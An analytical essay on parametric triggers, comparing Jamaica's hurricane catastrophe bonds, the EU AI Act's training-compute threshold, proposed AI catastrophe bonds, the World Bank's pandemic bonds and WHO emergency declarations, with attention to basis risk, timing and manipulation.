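*Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, Xuan You's article for actuaries, treats Beryl as an example of basis risk. Meenan argues that it wasn't one. Jamaica's bond was for storms severe enough to occur about once in 42 years, whereas Beryl was only the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years relative to the size of the economy. Jamaica's finance ministry had said it did not expect every storm to trigger every instrument. The country's other arrangements could also cover the government's costs, which Meenan estimates at $85 million to $200 million.

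The comparison with earlier storms is the best of these arguments, although 25 years is a short record for judging such rare events, as Meenan concedes. Jamaica planned well by having other funds available, but we can learn little from that about the bond's trigger. The largest was a credit line with $207 million available, which Jamaica would have had to repay.

The two sides define Y differently. If Y is everything Beryl cost the government and P is the payout from the bond, B lies between $85 million and $200 million. If Y is only the severe loss that the bond was meant to cover, Y and P were both zero and the trigger worked perfectly. If an AI contract doesn't state which condition its indicator represents, the parties can end up in the same dispute.

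### Melissa and the 2026 renewal

Hurricane Melissa, the most powerful storm to strike Jamaica, made landfall in October 2025. Nine days later, the calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, confirmed that the storm's path and pressure qualified for the full $150 million (World Bank, 2025). The same formula had paid nothing for Beryl. Jamaica had the money by December and did not have to prove any damage to receive it.

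The choice of data made this speed possible. Older parametric bonds sometimes waited weeks or months for final storm data, and forecasters could revise the figures in the meantime, according to Artemis. Jamaica's bond used a file of storm positions and pressures that the Hurricane Center releases very soon after a storm. The data were public, so market analysts could plot Beryl's track against the boxes the morning after it passed, and a calculation agent that announced a different result would have had to explain it.

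In May 2026 Jamaica renewed its cover, this time for $200 million over four hurricane seasons. The World Bank had planned a smaller bond but enlarged it to meet investor demand (World Bank, 2026).

| | 2024 bond | 2026 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | $150 million | $200 million |
| Indicator | Storm path and central pressure in 19 boxes | The same |
| Payout | 30 to 100 percent | The same |
| Calculation agent | AIR Worldwide | Moody's RMS |
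| Modelled chance of a payout each year | 2.34 percent | 3.86 percent |
| Modelled loss to investors each year | 1.5 percent | 2.48 percent |
| Investors' return above interest | 7 percent | 6.75 percent |

The new trigger has almost the same design as the old one and lacks the soft trigger that the critics wanted. The modelled chance of a payout rose from about one in 43 a year to one in 26. This increase could come from the switch in modelling firm from AIR to Moody's, whose model may predict more severe storms, rather than from easier pressure thresholds. Artemis' *Jamaica returns for new $150m World Bank cat bond* reported that the boxes appeared similar to those of 2024 and cautioned against comparing the expected losses directly.

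Investors accepted a slightly lower return on a bond with a higher modelled loss. This seems to contradict the World Bank's claim that easier triggers cost more, but it is poor evidence either way, because prices across the market were higher in 2024.

### Training compute as AI's parametric trigger

The EU AI Act already uses a parametric trigger by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. That classification has had more serious consequences since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

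The compute threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, while the criteria for systemic risk had less priority. That order is unfortunate, because good criteria might identify a dangerous model that needed little compute, and no revision of the threshold will.

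Training compute is easier to manipulate than air pressure. Jamaica cannot change the pressure inside a hurricane, and a disinterested agency measures it. A developer chooses how much compute to use and reports the figure itself, so it can stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 operations to stay below the threshold. Outsiders cannot recalculate the total from public data the way analysts did with Beryl's track.

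Air pressure also has a fairly stable relationship with the strength of a storm, while the capability that a given amount of compute can produce keeps growing as training methods improve. Assume that efficiency doubles every year, so that a developer needs half as much compute each year to reach the same capability. After t years, a model as capable as one that originally took 10^25 operations needs only

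C(t) = 10^25 / 2^t

operations. After two years that is 2.5 × 10^24, a quarter of the threshold. A developer could then train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, remain below the line, and have the equivalent of a 3.6 × 10^25 model from two years before. The trigger would miss it, although nobody had misreported anything.

Whether the EU should lower or raise the threshold depends on the trigger's purpose. To catch every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall to 2.5 × 10^24 after two years. Catching only the leading models requires raising it as the largest training runs grow. If those runs grow fourfold each year, which is again an assumption, the threshold would need to reach 1.6 × 10^26 after two years, 64 times the other figure. Tens more models are expected to exceed the threshold, but that is a reason to raise it only if the rules are meant to cover the leading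 models alone.

The Commission can limit these errors by overriding the compute figure, which makes the trigger a mixture of the kind Ahmed and Rambarran wanted for Jamaica. A mixture is easier to adopt in a law than in a bond, since a regulator has no investors who will charge it for the uncertainty. But it makes the compute figure less important than it looks, because protection against a capable model trained with little compute depends entirely on whether the Commission is willing and able to investigate.

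### The missing trigger for an AI catastrophe bond

Some researchers have proposed catastrophe bonds for AI, partly to fund compensation and partly because the bonds' price would show how likely investors think a disaster is. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found no public product that covers losses spread across many insurers when one widely used model fails. They conclude that catastrophe bonds for such failures have not appeared because the market has no accepted parametric trigger.

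A hurricane starts outside the insured businesses, and instruments can measure its strength, for example by its central pressure. A faulty update to a popular model might cause thousands of companies to make the same mistake on the same day, but it has no obvious equivalent measurement. Leung and colleagues consider several substitutes, including an outage, a developer's decision to withdraw or roll back a model, and a threshold for total insurance claims. An outage or a rollback may have little connection with insured losses.

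Suppose a bond pays $100 million whenever a leading model is offline for 24 hours. An outage over a holiday weekend might cost the insured companies $5 million, so B would be −$95 million. Another model might stay online for a month while it miscalculates drug doses, causing losses of $400 million. The bond would pay nothing, and B would be $400 million. A trigger based on total claims would track the losses much better, but the insurers would supply the data and investors would have to wait for the claims to settle.

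A rollback trigger would also be under the developer's control. Leung and colleagues rate the potential for manipulation as low because the insurers that buy the cover do not control the model. That reasoning holds only while the developer has no stake in the bond. A developer that had sponsored the bond could trigger a payment by withdrawing a model, and one that had invested in it could avoid a loss by leaving a faulty model online.

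Better formulas will be hard to design without a record of past disasters. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) explains that AI catastrophes have produced too little loss data to estimate how strongly extreme losses tend to occur together. It suggests using cloud outages, faulty model releases and software supply chain failures as substitutes. These are reasonable analogies for a model that stops working, but not much help with a model that helps someone make a weapon.

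*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) doubts that a bond market could fill this gap by itself. AI companies know far more about their systems than investors do, and a bond can't be sold until someone has done an expensive risk assessment. The price would therefore depend on the standards and audits that some supporters hope it could replace. Leung and colleagues expect catastrophe bonds to come late, after insurers have gathered enough incident data to define a trigger. Before then, they predict, insurers will cap or exclude losses from the failure of a shared model.

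A rule that requires a safety review when a model reaches a certain capability avoids part of this difficulty, because its indicator has to track only the capability and no payment has to match a loss. A bond triggered by the same capability could also pay out when there was no loss, since a model can be able to cause a disaster for years without causing one.

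## Why did the World Bank's pandemic bonds pay late or not at all?

Disease outbreaks and faulty AI models have no equivalent of a storm's central pressure, which a disinterested agency can measure. The World Bank therefore tied the trigger for the first pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, to the cases and deaths that governments report, and added several other conditions. The bonds paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). They paid for COVID-19, but only 15 weeks after the official start of the outbreak.

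### Two classes of bond and a cash reserve

The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. Donors were slow to pay for the response. In 2016 the World Bank announced the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF), which was meant to have money ready for the next such outbreak in the world's poorest countries.

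The PEF had two sources of money, called windows. The insurance window could pay up to $425 million if an outbreak met fixed conditions. The cash window held donations, starting with €50 million from Germany, which a steering body could release for outbreaks that did not meet those conditions. The insurance consisted of $320 million in bonds and $105 million in swaps, contracts that cover the same risk without the investor buying a bond. Offering both attracted different types of investors and helped lower the price, as Milhench (2017) reported in *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks*.

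Later accounts sometimes confuse the two classes of insurance. The terms below come from the World Bank's launch announcement (2017) and its *Fact Sheet* (2020).

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases | New flu viruses, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
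| Bondholders' return above a benchmark interest rate | 6.5 percent | 11.1 percent |
| Most that investors could lose to a coronavirus | 16.67 percent | 100 percent |

The countries eligible for payouts paid nothing for the cover. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums over its lifetime. Japan and Germany funded the premiums at launch, and Australia joined later.

### The conditions for a payout

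The World Health Organization (WHO) supplied the figures. The calculation agent was AIR Worldwide, which had also modelled the risk before the sale. Class B could pay out for a coronavirus only if the outbreak met all six conditions in the table. "Borrowing countries" here means countries that can borrow from the World Bank, including middle-income ones such as China.

| Condition | Requirement | When COVID-19 met it |
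|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began | March 24, 2020 |
| Cases | A rolling total of at least 250 | By late February |
| Deaths | At least 250 in borrowing countries | By late February |
| Spread | More than one country with at least 20 deaths each | About February 27 |
| Confirmation ratio | Confirmed cases make up more than 20 percent of all cases | By AIR's report of April 16 |
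| Growth rate | Cases in borrowing countries are growing exponentially | Week of March 31 |

Class A had similar conditions but required 2,500 deaths, according to Next Finance.

AIR calculated the growth condition for each week from that week's WHO data and the following week's. In a simplified example with invented numbers, China's new cases fall from 5,000 one week to 1,000 the next, while new cases in all other borrowing countries triple from 500 to 1,500. The combined figure drops from 5,500 to 2,500, so the outbreak fails the test even though cases are rising fast in the countries that need the money.

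### Ebola in the DRC, 2018–2020

Class B covered Ebola. According to Artemis, it would pay out only if an outbreak caused more than 250 confirmed deaths and affected more than one country. The outbreak also had to be growing fast enough.

By December 2018 the DRC had enough confirmed deaths for a 30 percent payout, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*. When the virus crossed into Uganda in June 2019, the DRC had almost 1,400 confirmed deaths, which would have raised the payout to 60 percent. If the swaps followed the same steps as the bonds, those percentages correspond to $45 million and $90 million, but the investors paid neither sum.

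The virus had crossed a border, but nearly all the deaths were in one country. GlobalCapital, a bond-market publication, later put the toll at 2,169 deaths and reported that the bonds had not paid because too few people had died in any other country.

Madhav and colleagues reply that the PEF was explicitly designed for epidemics in several countries, so critics should have objected to that choice rather than to the details of the trigger. They are right that the trigger followed its terms. But the multi-country design is hard to defend if the aim is to contain a disease, because requiring deaths in a second country holds back the money until containment has failed.

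The cash window partly made up for this. It gave $50 million to the response in 2019, slightly more than the first step of the insurance would have paid. It had also given $11.4 million for an earlier outbreak in the DRC in 2018. The money went to WHO and UNICEF at the Congolese government's request. The steering body could approve these grants without any deaths in Uganda.

### COVID-19, from first reports to payment

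The contract's time periods for COVID-19 ran from December 31, 2019. WHO declared an international emergency on January 30. By February 26 China had reported 2,715 deaths, enough to meet the threshold for both classes of bond, and the next day Iran reported a total of 26. Iran's toll satisfied the spread condition in substance, but the contract required WHO's figures.

The 12 weeks ended on March 24. AIR's first report, on April 9, found that growth was not positive. Artemis suggested that this could be because China's new cases had fallen sharply. A second report, dated April 16 and announced the next day, found that the outbreak had met the growth condition in the week of March 31.

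The payout was $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. Class B investors lost all $150 million of their bonds and swaps. Class A investors lost 16.67 percent of $275 million, or about $45.8 million. Madhav and colleagues attribute the whole payout to Class A, which could not have paid that much for a coronavirus.

On April 27 the steering body divided the money among 64 countries. Each received between $1 million and $15 million, depending on its population and reported cases, with extra weight for fragile and war-torn states. The Bank says they had received all the money by September 30.

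### Whether the money came too late

The waiting period caused far more of the delay than the growth test, which critics have mostly blamed. The test used two weeks of data, and AIR had three more days to report. Even an outbreak that met every other condition immediately could not have triggered a payout before April 9, the hundredth day. The failed first test added about a week.

The money then took up to five and a half months to reach the countries. This delay was longer than the time from the start of the outbreak to AIR's finding, and no change to the trigger would have shortened it. Speed is the main advantage of a parametric trigger, but here decisions about how to divide the money took away much of that advantage. Jamaica's bond avoided this problem because it had a single beneficiary. Madhav and colleagues recommend clearer rules for dividing the money in future schemes.

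The World Bank defends the timing by pointing out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62 percent of the world's total, when the outbreak met all the conditions. By this measure, the money came early in their epidemics. The count may be too low, because countries that can test few people report few cases. But the worst was presumably still to come in many of these countries, and they could use the money for protective equipment, tests and hospital beds.

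The disagreement is partly about what the bonds were for. GlobalCapital described them as helping to prevent a disaster by paying in the early stages of an outbreak. Madhav and colleagues place the PEF among schemes that pay later, when the evidence is firmer and full containment may no longer be possible. The terms fit the second description much better, because a scheme that pays only after 12 weeks and 250 deaths can help hospitals cope with an epidemic but is unlikely to stop one. The PEF also excluded countries that bordered an outbreak but had no cases yet, although they had the best chance of keeping the disease out.

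An earlier trigger is possible. African Risk Capacity, which insures African governments against disasters, offers Senegal a policy that counts laboratory-confirmed cases of Ebola and related viruses and aims to pay in the earliest stages of an epidemic. Madhav and colleagues note that case counts are very uncertain that early. Investors would have to accept more false triggers and would presumably charge for the added risk.

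The payout was also small, averaging about $3 million per country, while the Bank made up to $160 billion available through its other programmes, according to *Pandemic bonds* (2021), a post on the British government actuaries' blog. Madhav and colleagues argue that no scheme at the time could have covered the cost of COVID-19, and that a fairer question is whether the PEF added to the money available from elsewhere. The PEF did add to it, although the donors could also have done so directly.

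### Whether anyone could follow the terms

The prospectus ran to almost 400 pages, according to Next Finance. In March 2020 Euromoney, a finance magazine, published an article on when the bonds would pay, then updated it three times within a week. The updates removed a requirement that the bonds did not have, added the growth and confirmation tests, and included the Bank's clarification that the outbreak had officially begun on December 31. A reader could hardly have worked out the payment date without that start date, which the Bank clarified more than nine weeks into a 12-week wait.

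Bond prices also suggest that some professional investors were confused about the terms. In early March, some dealers marked Class A bonds down to between 75 and 80 cents on the dollar, a discount of at least 20 percent, although a coronavirus could cost holders at most 16.67 percent. The prices don't prove that anyone misread the contract, because investors may have wanted to sell quickly or may also have feared a flu pandemic.

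Madhav and colleagues attribute the complexity to bargaining between countries and investors over how much proof a payout should require. The growth test may have been meant to show that an outbreak would still be getting worse when the money arrived. That aim is sensible, but a country that slows an outbreak with its own money can fail the test. Outsiders also lacked easy access to the method and data needed to repeat AIR's calculation. By contrast, analysts could check Jamaica's bond within a day of Hurricane Beryl.

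Each extra condition also reduces the chance of a payout. Suppose an outbreak of the intended kind has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of six conditions, and the chances are independent. Its chance of meeting all six is then 0.8^6, or about 26 percent. Real outbreaks that meet one condition are more likely to meet the others, so the true figure would be higher, but a negotiator who accepts one more reasonable-sounding condition may lower the chance of a payout more than they realize. *Consider inequality*, an article from early in the pandemic, reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the PEF's insurance criteria.

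### What the insurance cost

Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and poor countries received $195.84 million, so the insurance turned out to be a good purchase. That result depended on COVID-19 arriving less than seven months before the cover was due to expire. If it had appeared a few years later, donors would have paid a similar amount and the insurance window would have paid nothing, even for Ebola.

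It is more useful to compare the price with the payout that donors could expect when they bought the cover. The modelling put investors' expected loss at 7.74 percent for Class B and 3.57 percent for Class A, according to Artemis. Dividing the margins in the table by those figures gives a price of about $1.43 per dollar of expected payout for Class B and $1.82 for Class A. Jamaica's 2024 hurricane bond cost about $4.70 on the same measure. The pandemic bonds were therefore cheap for insurance of this type if the model was right, but there have been few pandemics to test such a model against.

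Even if the insurance was cheap, it may not have been the best use of the money. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four schemes for financing the response to disease, including the PEF, and found design flaws, a lack of transparency and private profiteering. Other critics wanted to spend the premiums on health services in poor countries. Next Finance replies that the bonds were meant to transfer some of the risk to investors, not to replace aid programmes.

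Donors could have put the $107.2 million into the cash window instead, where all of it would have been available for the Ebola outbreak. Even if they had spent none of it on Ebola, however, they would have had about $89 million less for COVID-19 than the insurance paid. Insurance makes sense for a rare disaster that would exhaust a cash reserve, but it was a poor choice for an ordinary Ebola outbreak, which a modest reserve could cover and which the bonds' conditions largely excluded.

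The Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020, and it closed the PEF in April 2021. It also cancelled a planned second round of bonds, although its president had said at the launch that the PEF would create "an entirely new market for pandemic risk insurance".

### Reported data and the temptation to change it

The terms for Ebola counted only confirmed deaths, and confirmation requires a laboratory. On November 20, 2018, Artemis reported 172 confirmed deaths in the DRC and another 47 that were probable. Counting both would have given 219, much closer to the threshold of 250. The PEF was for the countries with the fewest laboratories, so the rule made the trigger slowest where money was most needed. Investors had a reason to insist on the rule. WHO can check governments' figures but depends on governments to provide them, and a government can inflate a count of suspected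 deaths much more easily than a count of confirmed ones.

There is no evidence that anyone manipulated the trigger in either outbreak. AIR applied the tests it had agreed to apply. The fault was in the design of those tests, whose requirements made the results unpopular.

Madhav and colleagues point out that a country close to the threshold could, in theory, delay measures against a disease until the payout was secure. They consider half-hearted measures more plausible, since strict ones damage the economy and a payout would cover some of the losses if weaker ones failed. But the PEF offered each country at most $15 million for COVID-19, and an epidemic costs far more than that. A government that reports an outbreak also risks travel bans and lost trade, as South Africa found when it was the first to report the Omicron variant of COVID-19. Most governments probably had stronger reasons to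 report too few cases than too many.

The rules for dividing the money, by contrast, gave poor countries with no known cases a reason to test more people. Only countries that had reported cases by April 22, 2020 received a share, and the minimum share was $1 million. This incentive came too late to affect the trigger, because AIR had already made its finding.

WHO was in a more awkward position than any government. It advised on the triggers, supplied the data, sat on the steering body without a vote and received PEF money for its own work on outbreaks. Nothing suggests that these roles influenced its figures, and the country totals were public. But the PEF, unlike Jamaica's bond, relied on measurements from an organisation that could benefit from a payout. It had few alternatives, since no other body collects such figures from nearly every country.

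AIR also both forecast the risk before the sale and later decided whether the outbreak met the conditions. A modelling firm might prefer not to announce a payout that it had forecast as unlikely. Fixed formulas and public data reduce the risk of such bias, but the growth test was the hardest condition for outsiders to check.

### The old Ebola terms applied to 2026

On May 15, 2026, the DRC confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola. The PEF no longer existed, but it would have covered the disease. The Bank's fact sheet lists the conditions for coronaviruses only, so this calculation combines the Ebola threshold of 250 confirmed deaths with three of the coronavirus conditions: the waiting period, the growth test and the minimum of 20 deaths in a second country.

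| Condition | Published figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 250 confirmed deaths | 115 in the DRC on June 10; 1,587 on July 30 | Met between those dates |
| 12 weeks since the start | Outbreak confirmed May 15 | Met on August 7 |
| Exponential growth | Weekly average of about 420 new cases to July 30, 570 to August 26, 480 to December 2 | Likely met in June and July, doubtful afterwards |
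| At least 20 deaths in a second country | Two in Uganda | Not met |

Uganda declared its outbreak over on July 28, after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths (Langtree, *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates*, 2026). On these figures, the bonds would never have paid. The DRC had 2,786 deaths by August 26, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). By December 2, when WHO described transmission as high and sustained, it had 6,209, almost 25 times the threshold for deaths.

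Any minimum above two for the second country would have blocked a payout, so the result doesn't depend on the minimum being exactly 20. With a minimum of one or two, Uganda would have met the condition by June 10, and the trigger would then have depended on the growth test.

The weekly averages show why that test might also have failed. Between June 10 and July 30, confirmed cases in the DRC rose from 598 to 3,605, or by about 420 a week. The week of July 20 alone brought 567, so the outbreak was accelerating. Over the next four weeks the average was about 570, so total cases were rising steadily rather than exponentially. These averages are too coarse to reproduce AIR's calculation, and some pairs of weeks may have passed the test. But the fastest growth seems to have come during the 12-week wait, when it could not yet lead to a payout.

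If the outbreak had passed the growth test at the first opportunity, AIR could have issued its report around August 23, on the timetable it followed for COVID-19. Deaths in the DRC were by then far above the level that would have triggered a 60 percent payout in 2019, so the insurance would have paid at least $90 million. More than 5,000 people had caught the disease by that date.

The second-country condition also made one government's payout depend on deaths in another country. Uganda stopped its outbreak after two deaths, and under the old terms that success would have prevented the DRC from being paid. No one could have expected either government to act differently for the sake of the bonds, and investors would have kept the money without needing to tamper with anything.

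The response received international finance even without the PEF. The Pandemic Fund, which mainly gives grants to help countries prepare for outbreaks, approved $220.6 million for the DRC's outbreak and for countries at risk, according to Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency. That is more than Class B could have paid for any outbreak. The grants did not require a minimum number of deaths in a second country, but governments had to request them and the fund had to approve them.

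## What happens when money and duties depend on a WHO emergency declaration?

The pandemic bonds paid out based on case data, so nobody had to declare an emergency first. WHO's trigger is discretionary. Its Director-General formally declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did so on May 17, two days after the DRC confirmed the outbreak.

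A WHO emergency declaration, formally a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), has mostly brought advice and attention, with few binding duties. But in 2009 several governments' vaccine contracts depended on a different kind of WHO finding, and this led to a scandal. Governments are now negotiating rules under which a declaration would oblige drug companies to give up part of their output.

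### How the Director-General decides

The process usually starts with the country that has the outbreak. Its officials ask four questions: whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of international spread, and whether it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, so a government cannot block the process just by staying silent.

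The Director-General then applies the definition of a PHEIC. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. None of these criteria has a numerical threshold.

Article 12 of the Regulations sets out the procedure, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the article's latest amendments. The Director-General must consult the affected country. If they agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what WHO should recommend. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The country can argue its case before the committee, but it cannot postpone the meeting or veto the result.

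The emergency committee cannot veto a declaration, because the Director-General has the final say. The Director-General also chooses the committee's members from a roster of experts, and they should include at least one nominated by the affected country. The committee's independence therefore depends heavily on the person it advises, whom WHO's member states elect.

A declaration leads to temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers and isolating patients. They are not binding and lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The indirect effects, such as border closures and trade restrictions by other countries, can be much larger. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (May 2026) told countries not to take such measures, because they come from fear and push travellers onto unmonitored routes. A country with an outbreak may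 want the help that a declaration attracts but dread its neighbours' response.

### A second, higher tier

Since September 19, 2025, the Director-General has also been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", the highest level of alert. It is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
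- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The words "high risk" allow the Director-General to act before hospitals are full. But all four conditions must hold, so an outbreak that devastates one country without threatening many others would remain an ordinary PHEIC.

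In January 2020, the COVID-19 committee objected to the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision. The new tier partly answers that complaint by giving WHO a third option, above the PHEIC. But the committee's members were hesitating over whether to declare any emergency at all, and a higher tier does not make that decision easier. Governments considered an "early action alert" below the PHEIC and rejected it.

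*The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, by Müller and Behrendt, objects that the amendments leave open whether a pandemic emergency has any legal consequences beyond those of a PHEIC. They guessed that the category was meant for use in the pandemic treaty then under negotiation. Their article is hostile to WHO's whole approach to COVID-19 and makes contested claims about vaccines, but the draft rules for drug companies show that they were right on this point.

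Eleven countries, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first, and those countries may accept them later. For now it is unclear what a pandemic emergency would mean in a country that has not accepted the category.

### Six contested decisions

Critics have accused WHO of declaring emergencies too late, too early and by the wrong procedure.

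| Outbreak | Decision | Main stated reason | Why it was contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | Declared August 8, 2014 | International spread | Guinea had reported the outbreak in March |
| Ebola, DRC | Declined three times, declared July 17, 2019 | A case in Goma, a city of two million | The virus had reached Uganda in June |
| COVID-19 | Declined January 23, declared January 30, 2020 | More cases outside China | WHO already knew that people were infecting one another |
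| Mpox | Declined in June, declared July 23, 2022 | Tedros found all three criteria met | Most of the committee disagreed |
| Mpox, new strain | Declared August 14, 2024 | Rapid spread in the DRC and to its neighbours | Africa CDC had declared its own emergency the day before |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | Declared May 17, 2026 | Signs of an outbreak much larger than reported | No committee had met |

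Internal WHO documents from 2014, which the Associated Press published in 2015, are direct evidence of political caution in the first case. Officials worried that a declaration could anger the affected countries, hurt their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. None of those worries is among the criteria for a PHEIC.

The 2019 committee publicly accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and that the cases in Uganda amounted to international spread, but it advised against a declaration because formal recommendations would not improve the response. A month later, after the case in Goma, it changed its advice and added that the world needed "to take notice". In both meetings, the experts weighed what a declaration would achieve as well as whether the outbreak fitted the definition. That is a sensible way to run a health emergency, but anyone who considers the consequences of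 a finding will also have to consider any money attached to it.

In July 2022 nine committee members opposed declaring mpox an emergency and six supported it. Tedros declared one anyway, the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee on this question. Müller and Behrendt complain that mpox had caused only five deaths and was spreading within a limited group of people. They want the Regulations to set a severity benchmark. The present definition doesn't require one, so Tedros did not break the rules. A benchmark would prevent some false triggers, but deaths lag behind infections, so a benchmark based on deaths can repeat the delays of the pandemic bonds.

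In 2024, Africa CDC declared an emergency a day before WHO did. This may have pressured WHO into declaring one too, but Tedros had announced a week earlier that he would convene a committee, and both organisations were assessing the same outbreak. The gap matters more to anyone drafting a contract, because a clause that refers to "the declaration of an international emergency" would have been open to dispute for that day, and the next gap could be much longer.

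### Ebola in May 2026

When Tedros declared the emergency on May 17, laboratories had confirmed eight cases in the DRC's Ituri province, and there were another 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. In June 2019, by comparison, the committee had advised against a declaration after about 1,400 confirmed and probable deaths in the DRC.

WHO explained in its statement why so few confirmed cases were enough. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many infections had gone undetected. Two travellers with no apparent link to each other had fallen ill in Kampala, Uganda's capital. At least four health workers had died with symptoms that suggested this kind of disease. Fighting and mining kept people moving, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed for this species of the virus. A fixed formula could have included any of these facts only if its designers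 had anticipated them.

The original statement listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the DRC's capital, but WHO corrected it the same day after a second test came back negative. The decision didn't depend on that case, and the thousands of confirmed cases in the DRC by the end of July supported Tedros's judgement.

WHO (2026) confirmed at a May 20 briefing that Tedros was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee. He had consulted the health ministers of both countries and cited the need for urgent action. The committee met on May 19 and agreed with him.

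The Director-General has a good but imperfect legal basis for acting alone. Under Article 12, when the Director-General and the affected countries agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General seeks the committee's views on recommendations, which implies that the finding can come first. But the same article lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider" before making a finding. If the committee had disagreed two days later, WHO would have had to choose between withdrawing the emergency and defending it against its own experts, and any contract that paid on the declaration would already have paid out.

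Tedros also found that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. The statement covers each of the PHEIC criteria but doesn't specify which of the four additional conditions the outbreak failed to meet. That omission mattered little in May, but it would matter a great deal if companies' duties depended on whether an outbreak was declared a pandemic emergency.

### What committee statements reveal about politics

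Hemmat, Amri and a colleague (2025) studied 101 statements that ten Emergency Committees issued between April 2009 and November 2023. Seven of the committees dealt with outbreaks that became PHEICs. One researcher read and coded every statement without preset categories, and the team then agreed on the main themes.

Researchers found that WHO emergency committees had applied the criteria for declaring an emergency inconsistently. The MERS committee advised against declaring an emergency partly because sustained spread between people had not been established. At its first meeting, the COVID-19 committee accepted that such spread was happening and still did not recommend a declaration. In 2016 the Zika committee cited "considerable gaps in knowledge" as a reason to declare an emergency, whereas other committees have asked for more information before recommending one. Committees have also cited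 the need for global attention, which is not a criterion.

The explanations have improved. Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 words from then on. In 2022 the mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria clearly and to set out its members' disagreements. But when WHO ended that emergency in May 2023, the committee did not go through the criteria in the same way.

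Two earlier studies had reached similar conclusions. Mullen and colleagues examined 66 statements up to the start of COVID-19 and found that committees often failed to explain which criteria an outbreak had met. Worsnop and colleagues found the advice on travel and trade hard to interpret.

Political influence could explain the inconsistent reasons, but so could different experts writing short statements about very different diseases. Hemmat and Amri acknowledge that private deliberations may have been more consistent than the published summaries. They may also have been less consistent, since a committee under pressure is unlikely to mention it in a press statement. Longer statements may only show that WHO has become better at writing them. The documents leaked in 2014 provide more information about political influence than all 101 statements.

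The statements are even less useful for measuring the influence of money. A researcher would need to compare similar outbreaks with and without large payments attached to a declaration. Ten committees are too few for that comparison, and the best-known payments depended on a finding other than the declaration.

### The vaccine contracts of 2009

WHO declared its first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on April 25, 2009, for a new H1N1 influenza virus known as swine flu. At the time it also used a separate six-phase scale for influenza pandemics. Phase 6, the highest, meant the virus was spreading in communities in at least two regions of the world. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared Phase 6 on June 11, when WHO had counted 144 deaths and nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries.

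Several European governments had signed "sleeping" contracts with vaccine manufacturers years earlier to secure priority access, because flu vaccine takes months to produce and global manufacturing capacity is limited. Britain's agreements with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter would take effect when WHO declared phase 6. The arrangement seemed prudent because neither the buyer nor the seller controlled the trigger, and both could see when it had occurred.

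The virus was milder than many experts had feared, and governments were left with vaccine they did not need. France ordered 94 million doses, cancelled 50 million, and vaccinated less than a tenth of its population. Critics began to ask who had advised WHO.

In June 2010 the BMJ, a medical journal, published an investigation by Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter. They reported that three scientists who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic had previously received money from Roche or GlaxoSmithKline, which sold such products. The scientists had disclosed these ties in other publications, but WHO had not mentioned them in the guidance. WHO was also withholding the names of the Emergency Committee members who had advised Chan.

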